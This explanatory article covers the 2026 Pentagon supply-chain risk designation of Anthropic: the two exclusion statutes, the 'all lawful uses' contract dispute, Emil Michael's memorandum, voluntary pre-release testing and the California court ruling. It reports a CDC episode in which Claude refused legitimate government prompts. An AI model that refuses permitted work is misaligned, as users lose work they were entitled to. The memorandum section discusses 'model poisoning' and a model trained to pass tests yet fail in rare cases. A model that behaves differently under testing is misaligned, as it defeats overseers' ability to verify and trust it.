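# Supply-chain risk designations of AI developers and voluntary early access to their models

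## Supply-chain risk laws and voluntary model testing

A supply-chain risk designation is a formal finding by a US government agency that buying from a particular company endangers national security systems. The finding lets the agency shut that company out of contracts, and out of the subcontracts beneath them. Congress wrote the laws behind such findings with sabotage in mind, for instance a supplier that hides spying code in software it sells to the military. In March 2026 the US Department of Defense used two of these laws against Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude family of AI models, after the company refused to drop two limits on what the military could do with Claude. (Officials and courts in 2026 mostly write "Department of War", which the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) describes as a secondary name under an executive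 order. "Pentagon" covers both.)

Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite results in August and September 2026. During those months, the company kept giving the government early access to its newest models and warning it about cybersecurity dangers, as several AI developers do without any legal duty. Understanding the dispute requires knowing how a commercial model ends up inside a military system, what the two laws allow, and what a developer gives the government when it opens a model for testing.

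### How a commercial model reaches the military

Anthropic runs its public chatbot itself, but for the armed forces it trains a model and hands it over to the Pentagon or to a prime contractor, a company that contracts directly with the government. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has also used Claude Gov, a set of versions for national security users, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners.

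A cloud company or software firm hosts the model and builds it into a larger system with its own data and access rules. One such system is Maven Smart System, made by the data-analysis company Palantir. The military used Claude mainly through Maven, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic*. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported that, until shortly before the designation, Claude was the only AI system that could operate in the Pentagon's classified cloud.

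Some subcontractors build Claude into the product they deliver, while others use it only to help make the product, for example to write code. Prime contractors and subcontractors together make up what the Pentagon calls the defence industrial base.

Anthropic gave the California court evidence, which the government did not rebut, that once a model is deployed the company cannot alter it, shut it down or read the prompts that military users type. Each new version is a whole new model, which the cloud providers and the Pentagon test themselves before it goes into service. They use prompts that resemble real tasks and compare the model's answers with a baseline and with human responses.

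The partners that host Claude for the Pentagon agree to Anthropic's usage policy. By January 2026 that policy allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but it still forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These two restrictions are the ones in dispute, and they are only contractual, since Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing them. The Pentagon wanted the terms to allow "all lawful uses" instead.

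This makes it hard for the Pentagon to remove a developer by ending one contract. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Cancelling that agreement would have left Claude running in the partners' systems. An exclusion power can also cover those systems.

### The two exclusion powers

The older of the two powers, section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, belongs to the Pentagon alone. Congress enacted the original version in 2010, out of concern that "the globalization of the information technology industry" had left the department's systems open to attack. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". Section 4713 of title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), gives a similar power to the heads of executive agencies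 in general, including the Pentagon's.

The definitions of supply-chain risk in sections 3252 and 4713 of the U.S. Code share much of their wording but differ in a few words that later mattered a great deal. Section 3252, *Requirements for information relating to supply chain risk*, concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage a covered system, "maliciously" add a function that the buyer does not want, or "otherwise subvert" the system. Section 4713 concerns "any person" who might sabotage a covered article, "maliciously" add such a function, take data from the article, or "otherwise manipulate" it.

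| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Year and purpose | 2010; to keep attackers out of sensitive military systems | 2018; to reduce supply-chain risk in federal purchases of information technology. Expires on 31 December 2033 |
| Who may use it | The secretaries of defense, the army, the navy and the air force | The head of an executive agency |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
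| What the law covers | National security systems, such as those for intelligence, command or weapons, and information technology that goes into them | Information technology in general, including all cloud services, telecommunications equipment, and products or services with embedded or incidental information technology |
| Advice the official needs first | Consultation with procurement or other relevant officials | A joint recommendation from the agency's chief acquisition officer and chief information officer that there is a "significant" risk |
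| Written findings | Exclusion is necessary to protect national security; less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same two findings, plus a statement of which purchases the exclusion covers |
| Notice to Congress | Yes, with the less intrusive measures the official considered | Yes, with the same |
| Notice to the company | None required | Yes, with the basis for the recommendation so far as security allows |
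| How the company can respond | No procedure in the statute | 30 days to submit information and argument before the decision, except in urgent cases |
| Which court reviews | The statute assigns none | Only the US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit, on a petition within 60 days |

Section 3252 does not define "adversary". In the context of 2010, the word suggests a foreign power or a terrorist group, but a government lawyer can argue that Congress wrote no such limit and that a domestic supplier can also turn hostile. The government does not need that argument under Section 4713, because "any person" plainly includes an American company.

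The verbs are harder to interpret. "Subvert" sounds like an attack. "Manipulate" could cover only tampering with ill intent, since it follows "sabotage" and "maliciously", or Congress could have deliberately chosen a neutral word. The D.C. Circuit appeals court took the broader view in September 2026, according to a law-firm summary on Mondaq (2026).

Until December 2024, section 3252 required the secretary to have a joint recommendation from two senior Pentagon officials, based on an intelligence risk assessment, finding a significant risk to a covered system. It also barred the secretary from delegating the decision to lower officials. Congress removed both rules about fourteen months before the Pentagon designated Anthropic. The Pentagon's own regulations still require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California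 pointed out, although the statute no longer does.

Section 4713 gives a company more protection, but an agency head can postpone most of it. If the head determines that an urgent national security interest requires immediate action, the agency may delay notifying the company, decide without hearing from it, and carry out the exclusion within 60 days of that decision. As soon as practicable afterwards, the agency must notify the company, promptly consider its response, and change the decision if the response warrants it. By then, the company may already have lost the business. The agency must also tell Congress within seven days of acting and review every determination once a year.

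Because of the rules on judicial review, one dispute went to two courts. The U.S. Code gives the D.C. Circuit exclusive jurisdiction over challenges under section 4713. That court can strike down an exclusion that is arbitrary, unconstitutional, outside the agency's authority, procedurally improper or not substantially supported by the record. The government may show classified parts of the record to the judges alone, so a company can lose because of evidence it was not allowed to see.

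Section 3252 has no such channel, so a company can bring an ordinary suit in a federal district court. But if the Pentagon formally limits disclosure of its reasons, its action is no longer open to review "in a bid protest before the Government Accountability Office or in any Federal court". The grammar does not make clear whether this phrase bars every kind of suit or only bid protests, which are formal challenges to contract awards. On 9 March 2026, Anthropic filed a petition in Washington under section 4713 and a lawsuit in California over its other claims, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

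### Losing a contract, exclusion and debarment

An agency that dislikes a supplier's terms can end the contract or let it lapse and buy from someone else, without deciding whether the old supplier is dangerous. Even the California court that ruled for Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon may choose whichever AI vendor it likes. The Yale Journal on Regulation (2026) described the Pentagon as passing over "ordinary procurement channels" in favour of a "rarely used" statute.

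Excluding a company attaches a security finding to it and can also affect other companies' contracts. Under either law, an agency may reject a bidder that fails a supply-chain standard or scores too low on a supply-chain factor. It may also refuse to let a prime contractor hire the company, or order the contractor to leave it out. Section 4713 also lets an agency declare that the company is not a "responsible source", which in procurement law means it is unfit to receive the contract.

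All of these steps must take place within a "covered procurement", roughly a purchase of covered technology in which supply-chain risk is already among the terms or the selection criteria. The Pentagon therefore includes a standard provision, *Notice of Supply Chain Risk* (2022), in solicitations to tell bidders that it may use section 3252 and may consider nonpublic information.

Under that structure, the text lets the Pentagon keep a company's products out of covered systems, but not forbid a defence contractor to use them in unrelated business. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth claimed a broader power on 27 February 2026, when he announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Three days later, the lawyers Mortlock, Mosman and Levine (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”* that this appeared to exceed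 the section's scope. They also warned that the Pentagon might enforce it informally anyway, and advised contractors to prepare alternatives to Claude. That advice seems right in practice, because a contractor that gets most of its income from the Pentagon may not wait for a court to rule on the law's limits.

Debarment bars a company from contracts across the federal government, usually for misconduct such as fraud, and the company normally gets notice and a chance to respond. It is broader than exclusion under section 3252, which covers only the Pentagon's national security systems, and its procedure is fairer. The California court supposed that Congress left the usual protections out of section 3252 because most hostile adversaries are foreign and have no due process rights under the US Constitution. American companies do have those rights, so the procedure became open to constitutional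 challenge when the Pentagon used it against one.

### Earlier exclusions

Anthropic called its supply-chain risk designation an action "historically reserved for US adversaries", in a statement quoted in Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026). Press accounts mostly agree. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic at Risk of Huawei-Like Ban After Pentagon Punishment* (2026) reported that the label had previously gone only to companies from adversary nations, such as the Chinese equipment maker Huawei. Quartz (2026) described Anthropic as the first domestic company to receive it.

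The American half of this claim looks solid, but an order from 2025 casts doubt on the "adversary nations" half. FASCSA also provides a route to exclusion outside section 4713. The Federal Acquisition Security Council, an interagency body, recommends that the government exclude a company, and the secretary of defense, the secretary of homeland security or the director of national intelligence can then order the exclusion.

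The intelligence director's office published the first FASCSA exclusion order on 18 September 2025, against Acronis AG, according to Morgan Lewis' *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025). The order had been in force since July, has no end date, and covers contracts with the intelligence community and systems that handle its most sensitive compartmented information. PilieroMazza's *FASCSA Enforcement Begins* describes Acronis as a cybersecurity company based in Switzerland, which is not generally considered a US adversary. The order gives no reason, as the National Law Review noted, and officials had announced no others since the government issued its rules for such orders in October 2023. There was therefore very little past practice to go on when the Pentagon turned to FASCSA in 2026.

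Mortlock and colleagues wrote that the Pentagon had earlier used section 3252 against Huawei and the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky, but they cited no instance. Huawei's equipment is subject to a separate ban, section 889 of a defence act of August 2018. Under that section, as it appears in the U.S. Code (2022), agencies may not buy equipment, systems or services that use "covered telecommunications equipment" (which includes Huawei's products) as a substantial or essential part. Congress imposed this ban itself, so no official had to find that Huawei might sabotage a particular system or consider whether a milder measure would be enough.

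The Pentagon may have used section 3252 more often than is publicly known, since the law lets it classify the determination and limit disclosure of the reasons. Anthropic described the label as "never before publicly applied to an American company", which leaves open the possibility of undisclosed uses.

Quartz describes both laws as built to protect federal systems from foreign adversaries. The history of section 3252 supports that description. It fits section 4713 less well, because Congress wrote "any person" there and forbade agencies to exclude an otherwise qualified company solely because it is foreign-owned. Section 4713 instead considers what a supplier might do to the product, whatever the supplier's nationality.

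### Testing a model before release

Unlike a supply-chain risk designation, which is compulsory, pre-release access depends on the developer's consent. The developer lets a government body test a model before the public can use it. The testers try to find out whether the model can do dangerous things, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a weapon, and then report back. The developer decides what to do with the results. In the United States the main testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the Commerce Department and was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. Its British counterpart is the UK AI Security Institute.

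Access is voluntary because no US federal statute requires a developer to submit a model before release, and CAISI has no authority to license a model or hold one back. It tests models under agreements that companies can decline, and the terms vary. Early access lets officials learn what a model can do before criminals and foreign states get to use it. The developer gets testers who may know things about weapons or foreign hackers that its own staff do not, and it has some reason to hope for the government's goodwill.

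When the Pentagon tests a model as a customer, it checks whether the model performs the tasks it wants done, and it can refuse to install one that fails. CAISI's testers look for dangers in a model that the government may never buy, so they have no purchase to withhold. A developer can also brief officials without letting them test anything, though developers often do both. Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies on Claude Mythos Preview, a model for defensive cybersecurity work, before anyone outside the company could use it, and gave government partners access later. It announced the model on 7 April 2026, about a month after the Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk.

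Whether such openness helps a developer depends on which benefit is meant. Trust here means officials' belief that a developer will act reliably and tell them the truth. Trust became a legal issue in its own right when the government told the California court that it "cannot trust Anthropic to ensure the integrity of its models". Eric Hamilton, a lawyer for the administration, said at a hearing that Anthropic might go beyond objecting to a military operation and manipulate the software so that it failed to work as the Pentagon expected.

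No buyer can inspect a large AI model the way an engineer inspects a circuit board, so every buyer relies partly on the developer's good faith. Anthropic says the Pentagon tests each version before using it and that the company cannot access or change a model afterwards, so the Pentagon has to rely much less on the company's good faith.

Bargaining power is a developer's ability to refuse or change the government's terms without ruinous loss. It depends partly on how badly officials need the model and how soon a rival could replace it. It also depends on how much of the developer's other business the government can damage, which a designation increases. Without a designation, Anthropic's refusal put at risk its own government contracts, the largest of them worth up to $200 million. The designation also threatened its sales to every defence contractor, and Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that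 it might lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars.

Officials may believe everything a company tells them and still reject its terms because a competitor will accept terms they prefer. They may also want a model from a company they distrust. In April 2026, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had started using Mythos while the designation was in force.

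## The contract dispute that led to the designation

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, the Pentagon agency that clears contractors for classified work, vetted Anthropic for 18 months and granted it a Top Secret facility clearance before the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. In June 2025 the Pentagon and the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, approved Claude for the most sensitive unclassified work that federal cloud services handle. The agreement worth up to $200 million followed in July. In August the GSA and Anthropic announced that Claude Gov would be available to civilian agencies, Congress and the courts.

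Throughout this period, Anthropic's terms for the military forbade lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no sign that the Pentagon saw these restrictions as a security problem, or that it identified any supply-chain risk in Anthropic before 2 March 2026. The vetting gives Anthropic only limited support, however, because a facility clearance mostly concerns foreign ownership and the handling of classified material, and doesn't show whether a supplier will go along with every mission.

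### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic were discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for giving its staff commercial AI models. The Pentagon told Anthropic it would first have to drop every usage restriction and let the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up all but two of its restrictions.

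Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering and a former Uber executive, led the talks for the Pentagon. In remarks carried by Fine Day Radio, he said he had reviewed Anthropic's existing contracts, some of them from the Biden administration, and found the terms too restrictive for the military's work. When he raised scenarios with the company, such as a Chinese hypersonic missile or a swarm of drones, Anthropic offered an exception each time. Michael decided exceptions would not work because he could not predict every use of AI over the next 20 years. He told the online magazine Pirate Wires that he also could not know every exception a department of three million people would need.

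This complaint about such contracts is reasonable. A ban with a list of exceptions works only as well as the people writing the list can predict what will be needed, and an officer under attack has no time to ask a supplier whether an exception covers a new case.

*Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that in one of these conversations, in early December, Michael asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, what would happen if hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and Claude could help to stop them. Amodei's answer outraged him. The two sides gave very different accounts of the exchange, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Anthropic told NBC News that every version of the contract it proposed would have allowed missile defence (*Anthropic offered Pentagon the ability to use AI systems for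 missile defense*). Michael's own account of the exceptions supports this, so missile defence itself was probably never the obstacle, though he objected to having to get permission for it.

Anthropic had a different reason for each restriction. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), Amodei wrote that frontier AI systems are "not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", an objection that a better model could one day remove. His objection to surveillance rested on the state of the law. AI can combine location records, browsing history and social connections, each harmless alone, into a detailed picture of any American's life, and it can do this for the whole population. Anthropic told the Pentagon that Congress had not written existing law with that in mind.

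Anthropic complained that much of the surveillance it feared is lawful, so an "all lawful uses" clause would not prevent it. The Pentagon replied that the restrictions were unnecessary because law and military policy already covered both surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*. If so, writing them into the contract would have changed little in practice for the Pentagon. But a defense secretary can change military policy alone, whereas he would need Anthropic's agreement to change the contract. A person familiar with the talks told The Philadelphia Inquirer that Michael's underlying position was that the government should have the final say over how the military uses the technology. Much of the quarrel makes more sense as a dispute over who decides than over any planned use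 of Claude, since neither side pointed to an autonomous weapon or a surveillance programme that the Pentagon was waiting to run on it.

### Three months of emails

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy on 9 January 2026. In a memorandum on AI strategy, he ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. He placed the order under a heading with the words "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". Michael presumably had less freedom after that to give one supplier special terms, though he and Amodei kept exchanging drafts until 4 March.

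Their emails became public at the end of June 2026 through the California lawsuit. Ramkumar, Somerville and Esteban (2026) reported in *Read the Emails Revealing How Anthropic’s Pentagon Relationship Fell Apart* that the talks had stalled over the holidays, partly because Amodei fell ill in December. On 14 January Michael wrote to restart the talks, hoping to hear a "revised POV". Amodei replied the next day with a long explanation of the restrictions. He wrote that they came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that he was not second-guessing how the Pentagon runs operations.

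Michael called the restrictions "just not workable" and offered "one more chance to align on core principles", according to The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026). He also told Amodei that the Pentagon does not distinguish between defensive and offensive weapons. This was a difficulty for Anthropic's approach, because an exception for missile defence needs some distinction of that kind. On 15 February, after another meeting, Amodei wrote in an email that some of Anthropic's intent might have been lost in the exchange of legal language (Internal Tech Emails, *Anthropic and Dario Amodei*, 2026).

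The California court described the private correspondence as consistently respectful, but relations outside it were getting worse. In January Amodei published a long essay that called for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democracies, and in February he discussed the subject with the New York Times. Meanwhile, reporters were citing unnamed sources in their accounts of the talks. Hegseth said in public that the Pentagon would not use AI models "that won't allow you to fight wars". Michael told Pirate Wires that he believes Anthropic leaked the negotiations to the press, while Amodei complained in an email about statements by "senior administration officials".

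Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it decided Anthropic was the wrong one. Michael did not accept, probably in part because the Pentagon had come to depend on Claude. Ma (2026), in *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’*, reported Michael's recollection of when defence leaders realised how indispensable Anthropic was and what losing access would mean.

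### Two threats and a deadline

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, gave the only detailed account of the meeting, which the government did not dispute in court. She said Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He added that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it. He did not suggest that Claude was unsafe or open to tampering.

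He then set a deadline of 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February. If Anthropic had not accepted "all lawful uses" by then, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the department, the department's partners or any other agency. Or the Pentagon might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it considers essential to national defence, to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions.

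Taken literally, the two threats contradict each other, because it makes little sense to force a company to supply software that might sabotage a weapons system. They fit together better if the Pentagon was worried about dependence. A military that relies on one supplier and dislikes its conditions can try to get rid of either the conditions or the supplier. But the exclusion laws are about sabotage, and Hegseth gave no hint of that worry on 24 February.

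By then the gap in the wording may have been small. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei told his staff that the Pentagon had accepted nearly all of Anthropic's terms and wanted to delete one more thing, the ban on "analysis of bulk acquired data", according to the newsletter Savvy Monk. Anthropic regarded that phrase as its safeguard against mass surveillance. The Pentagon says it offered a compromise in the last days. Anthropic answered that the offer's legal wording would let the Pentagon ignore the safeguards whenever it liked, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Pentagon official blasts Anthropic CEO as a 'liar' with a 'God-complex'*, which drew on CNN's reporting.

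Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. But he could not "in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. Michael responded on X that Amodei was a "liar" with a "God-complex" who wanted to personally control the US military.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. He called the company "radical left" and "woke", accused it of trying to "strong-arm" the military, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help with the transition. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and that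 the Pentagon's contractors could have no commercial dealings with the company. He accused Anthropic of "arrogance and betrayal" and of seeking "veto power" over operations.

Michael wrote his risk memorandum on Monday 2 March, one business day after the posts, and Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. On 4 March Anthropic received a letter designating it under section 3252, with immediate effect and 30 days to appeal. A notice under section 4713 arrived the same day, but Anthropic did not receive the determination behind it until 19 March, according to its brief to the D.C. Circuit (Anthropic, 2026). The company had already sued by the time it learned the Pentagon's detailed reasons.

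Michael was still negotiating on the morning of 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation. He sent Amodei new contract language with the comment "I think we are very close here", and added that he was running out of time. The next day he announced on X that there was no active negotiation with Anthropic, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

In between, The Information had published Amodei's internal memo of 27 February. In it he attacked the Pentagon and OpenAI and argued that the administration disfavoured Anthropic for supporting AI regulation and for not supporting Trump. Semafor reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the leak infuriated the administration and pushed it to carry out the designation. The timing is evidence against the leak having prompted the designation, since Hegseth had signed it a day before the memo appeared, but the leak could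 still have ended the talks.

Amodei apologised on 5 March. According to The American Bazaar, he wrote that he had written the memo within hours of the posts by Trump and Hegseth and the news of OpenAI's deal. He added that it did not reflect his considered views. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Anthropic still planned to sue.

### The Michael memorandum

According to the California court, Michael's four-page memorandum contains the government's entire rationale. He was both the Pentagon's negotiator and the author of its risk assessment, so he was judging the conduct of the company he was bargaining with. He set out a legal claim and several technical ones before discussing that conduct.

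The legal claim is that Anthropic sought an "operational veto" by insisting on terms stricter than the law, and that this fits the definition of a supply-chain risk in section 3252. Under this claim, the danger lies in the contract itself. But contract terms are open and known in advance, while the statute refers to sabotage and subversion, so the memorandum's argument also required a more covert threat.

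Michael wrote that Anthropic could use hidden access to try to disable Claude, or alter its behaviour, "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He said the Pentagon would be operating a "black box controlled by a hostile party" that might contain backdoors. He did not describe how Anthropic would gain that access, and the company's evidence that it has no access to a deployed model went unanswered. On 17 March Michael told the court that Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. But in his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the danger of updates.

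He also warned of "drift", meaning that Claude could get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. The same objection applies, since Anthropic can replace a deployed model but not update it. When the government later argued the case in full, its lawyers described the threat as "model poisoning", the deliberate corruption of a future version.

The narrower claim is much better than the original one. Anthropic alone decides how to train the next Claude, including what the model will refuse to do, and no set of test prompts can cover every situation a military system will meet. A company could deliberately train a model to behave well in tests and fail in some rare circumstance. The D.C. Circuit judges who ruled for the Pentagon in September relied on the related point that Anthropic admits it builds restrictions into Claude to stop the model from doing things the company wants to prevent, according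 to the Associated Press story in myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

Anthropic replies that Claude Gov, the version for national security users, works differently. The commercial Claude has safeguards that can intervene when someone uses it for harm, while Claude Gov only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see. The two disputed restrictions exist only as written terms. But training still shapes what Claude Gov will do, so some of the worry remains.

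The same worry applies to every developer. The Pentagon's lawyers conceded in California that Anthropic's technology is no riskier than any other black-box model. OpenAI, Google and xAI also train their own models and could corrupt a future version. Michael therefore had to explain why Anthropic in particular might do so, and he cited the company's behaviour.

He described a risk that rose during the negotiations from a "potentially manageable" technical and business matter to an "unacceptable national security threat". In his account, it rose when Anthropic insisted on its terms of service, and again when the company claimed "an approval role in the operational decision chain". It rose further in the final weeks, when Anthropic used the talks for publicity and behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and finally when its leaders questioned the use of Claude during active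 military operations.

The alleged approval role is the most serious of these charges, if true. Michael later said it referred to a 4 December meeting where Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its restrictions. Heck swore that nobody raised an approval role during the negotiations and that the claim first appeared in court filings, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic court filing reveals Pentagon said both sides were “very close”* (2026). Both could be sincere, because a company that offers to consider exceptions by telephone may think it is being flexible, while an official responsible for missile defence will hear that a supplier wants to be asked first. Still, the offer concerned exceptions to two restrictions and would not have given Anthropic a say over operations in general.

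Michael cited Anthropic's public statements as grounds for distrust. This helped Anthropic more than the Pentagon, because the California court treated it as direct evidence of unlawful retaliation for speech.

Michael gave yet another reason on the All-In podcast, Semafor reported. He feared that Claude had a "policy bias" from Anthropic's culture, its staff and its constitution (the company's document on how Claude should behave). He did not want Lockheed Martin using Claude to design weapons, though he had no objection to Boeing using it for commercial jets. His worry was that Claude might give slanted advice even if Anthropic was honest, and this may be closer to what he actually believed than the talk of backdoors. It would be a reason to test Claude thoroughly on design work or to use something else for it.

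### The two incidents

The government's lawyers cited two episodes to show that the danger was real. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) found that Claude was refusing some of its prompts. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, whose safeguards Anthropic had not adapted to government work. Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the CDC. The court found no evidence that the CDC considered the refusals malicious or negligent, or that it was unhappy with the solution.

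The episode supports one part of the Pentagon's case. Anthropic's choices in training and safeguards can stop a government user from doing legitimate work, and the user may not find out until it happens. That would matter in a hospital laboratory or a missile battery, whatever the company intended. But the episode is weak evidence that Anthropic is willing to commit sabotage, because the refusals were visible, Anthropic helped to end them, and the CDC was not using the version made for national security customers.

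In the other episode, according to Michael, an Anthropic executive talking to a software vendor that supports Pentagon operations questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Michael did not name the executive or identify any step Anthropic took to stop the use. The government's record does not show whether the question was about Claude's ability to do the task, the morality of the operation or something else. Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection.

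An official could fairly find the question alarming, because it came during active operations from a supplier already in dispute over what the military was allowed to do, and the Pentagon heard of it secondhand. Yet the memorandum described the use as clearly permitted under the existing contract, and the operation went ahead without interference from Anthropic. This suggests that when the company dislikes a mission, it asks a question and then drops the matter.

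### What the other developers signed

OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI also had contracts to supply models to the military, as Fortune (2026) reported on the day of the deadline. According to The Verge's *AI vs. the Pentagon*, OpenAI and xAI had reportedly already accepted "any lawful use". But in an open letter supporting Amodei on 26 February, employees of OpenAI and Google wrote that the Pentagon was still trying to get both companies to agree to what Anthropic had refused. The two accounts may concern different contracts.

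OpenAI announced a new deal with the Pentagon within hours of the posts by Trump and Hegseth. It stressed that the deal included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed in his leaked memo as "safety theater". In his apology, he noted that OpenAI had later described the announcement as confusing. According to Robo Rhythms' *Amodei’s Leaked Memo Was Right and the Apology Was the Mistake*, an opinion piece on Amodei's side, his more specific criticism was that the limits on autonomous weapons rested on a Pentagon policy of keeping a human in the loop, which Hegseth could change on his own. The criticism is sound for any contract that only refers to current policy, because the supplier is promising to accept whatever the policy becomes.

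The Pentagon signed contracts with seven companies on 1 May but has not published them in full. Robo Rhythms found no public wording from any of the seven that excludes the analysis of bulk data, the issue that had stalled Anthropic's talks, but unpublished clauses could exclude it. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how far the companies gave up their own limits, or whether some of them obtained part of what Anthropic had publicly demanded.

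An OpenAI representative told a conference that the company was working to have its rival's designation removed, saying the government should not apply it to an American company with such an important tool, according to The Decoder. A trade association whose members include Amazon, Apple and Nvidia also wrote to the Pentagon with concerns. Michael may have had a personal interest in the outcome, because his financial disclosures showed that he held stock in xAI, as The Next Web noted from reporting by The Guardian and ProPublica. The stock does not show that he favoured xAI, and Hegseth made the decision to designate.

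Anthropic differs from the other companies far more clearly in its refusal to accept "all lawful uses" than in its record on testing or safety. Hegseth tied the designation to that term on 24 February, at a meeting where he praised Claude's capabilities and raised no concern about its security. When the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation in April, the judges said Anthropic's refusal had prompted it, in an order reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Michael's memorandum did not compare Anthropic's test results with anyone else's. Anthropic's clearance and cloud approvals did not prevent the designation, which was not based on any failure in testing.

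Anthropic's refusal may not fully explain the designation. If the open letter was accurate, Google had not yet agreed to the term on 26 February, and the Pentagon neither publicly threatened it nor designated it. The government's lawyers told the California court that Anthropic might secretly alter a model in advance, whatever rights the contract gave the Pentagon. On that theory, signing by the deadline would not have removed the risk, which is hard to reconcile with Hegseth's ultimatum.

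The government maintains that it would have reached the same assessment if Anthropic had refused privately. It points out that Amodei had campaigned for AI safety for years without penalty, and that the Pentagon acted only after he rejected the contract term. The timing is a fair argument that the Pentagon would not have acted without the refusal. It does less to explain why the Pentagon did more than switch suppliers, which Amodei had offered to make easy. The language of the posts and Michael's list of grievances suggest that the public quarrel was a large part of the reason. Anthropic was the only one of the four to refuse publicly, so it is uncertain how the Pentagon would have treated a developer that refused privately.

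## The California ruling against the designation

On 26 March 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California suspended the government's measures against Anthropic because she found that the company was likely to win. On 27 August she ruled for the company in a 59-page opinion. Anthropic had challenged President Trump's order that every agency stop using its technology, Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings between the company and the Pentagon's contractors, and the formal designation under section 3252. Lin had no power over the parallel designation under section 4713, which the D.C. Circuit upheld on 25 September.

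The judge declined to rule on who should decide what a military AI system is fit to do, the question that had started the dispute. She called it a question of public policy in the court's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). Everyone agreed that the Pentagon could drop Claude for a vendor that accepted "all lawful uses". The case was about what else the government did.

### From the March hearing to the August judgment

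A preliminary injunction preserves the status quo until the court decides the case. To get one, Anthropic had to show that it would probably win, that it would otherwise suffer irreparable harm, and that an injunction was fair and in the public interest. Customers were already delaying or cancelling deals, which was evidence of harm, so most of the argument was about whether Anthropic would probably win.

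At the hearing on 24 March the government's lawyer abandoned much of what Hegseth had announced. He said he knew of no statute that authorised the ban on commercial dealings, and he agreed that it had "absolutely no legal effect at all". When Lin asked why Hegseth had posted it, the lawyer answered, "I don't know." Yet the government would not agree to an order against the ban, because the Pentagon was still assessing the situation. The lawyer also said he was not aware that the Pentagon knew of any way Anthropic could change its models without the department's consent, and that an audit of the question was under way. Three weeks earlier the Pentagon had given that kind of access as a reason for the designation.

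In the *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026), Lin barred the agencies from carrying out the president's order and barred the Pentagon from enforcing Hegseth's announcement or the section 3252 designation. She delayed the injunction for seven days and set Anthropic's bond at $100. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, but did not ask for an emergency stay. The injunction therefore remained in force for five months.

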